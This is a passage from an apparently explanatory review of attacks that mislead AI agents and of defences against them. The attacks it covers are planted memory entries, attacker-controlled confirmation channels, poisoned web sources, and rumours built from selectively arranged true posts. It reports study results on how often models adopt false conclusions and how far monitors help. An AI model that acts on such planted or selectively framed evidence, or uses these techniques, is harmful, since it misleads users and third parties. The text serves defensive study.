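The separation also has to affect what the model sees. In Motwani's tests of source labels, one model often acted on values even when the program showed it they were untrusted. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a memory that marks uncertain entries as provisional and leaves them out of searches by default. That protects the model from a false entry, but it could also hide a true warning. The program that pays bills should therefore look for pending claims about a supplier just before it pays, and present any it finds as questions to settle.

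At that point, the agent needs to check only the facts that decide whether the action is safe. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must delete temporary files and email a note saying it has finished. Its memory lists a folder as disposable and an address as approved. Asking "are you sure?" may not settle either point. The agent could instead check whether the folder now contains shared results, or move the files somewhere it can restore them from. A reversible action reduces H, so the agent can sometimes act safely without settling the question.

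### When the evidence is missing or planted

Some claims are hard to check because nobody else has written about them yet. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, fake charities were the most successful attack, and the unprotected models passed along 99.5% of them. People often want to donate right after a disaster, before reliable information about a new charity is available. Private facts, such as a colleague's new address, may never appear in any public source. The agent then has to ask someone who knows, wait, or do without the information.

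An attacker can also supply the evidence. If the email assistant checks the colleague's new address by writing to it, the attacker will confirm the change. The assistant should instead use the old address or a phone number it had before the message arrived, so that the sender can't choose who confirms the change. Writing to the old address won't help if the attacker controls that account too.

Agents that search the web have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues tried to protect one of their agent programs by telling it to verify important claims and by having a second agent check each claim in the finished report. Depending on the model, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion with no defence, and 15% to 62% did with both. For the model with the 62% rate, using both defences was slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same sources as the first, so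 it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

### True statements chosen to mislead

T can also mislead B without saying anything false. Suppose T has explored 15 breezy squares and found a pit to the north of five. It tells B only about the other ten. Every report is true, and B could confirm each one by visiting the squares. If B used only deduction, it would be safe, because valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. But if B generalises from examples, it may decide that breezy squares rarely have a pit to the north, and walk into [2,3].

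Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested such attacks with 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. A group of language-model agents selected facts from real reports, rewrote them as short posts and arranged them to suggest the rumour without stating it as fact. For example, some posts about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed a police officer at the scene early in the attack, and later posts reported his death. An agent that read them concluded he was the first victim, which no post had established.

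Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Some rumours were unverified, not known to be false, so the test measures whether agents accept more than the posts establish. A majority vote of five agents still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A further model that reviewed the posts and the five agents' reasoning accepted 58% to 70%. All of them worked from the same selection of facts, so adding models added no evidence. None of the 14 is among today's strongest models.

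Fact-checking each post wouldn't help, because each post is true. Hu and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks whether any single post would establish the conclusion. For example, reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers may suggest that an airport has closed, but only something like an official closure notice would establish it. If the posts strongly suggest a conclusion but none establishes it, the monitor warns the agent, which can then answer "uncertain".

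This raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 11 to 29 percentage points on the original events, and by 6 to 14 points when the researchers replaced the names and regenerated the posts. But 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, and "uncertain" counted as a correct answer to a rumour, so an agent that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the models scored 68% to 77% on the renamed events, and less on the original ones. The monitor found a post that established the conclusion for only 39% of the true claims about the original events, partly because it doesn't combine evidence from several posts. Much of the improvement may therefore come from greater caution, which also leads agents to reject true claims.

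An attacker can also use a true statement to keep agents from exploring part of a problem. *Good Science with Suppression* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) describes experiments in which one member of a team of research agents posted that certain negative values tended to make a calculation unstable, and recommended starting with positive ones. The other agents stopped exploring the negative values, where valid solutions also existed. This is one researcher's own account, but it illustrates a gap in checking claims one by one, because the warning was accurate and the harm came from what the agents never examined. The suggested remedy is to make agents confirm that they have looked at every known branch of a problem before they study any one closely.
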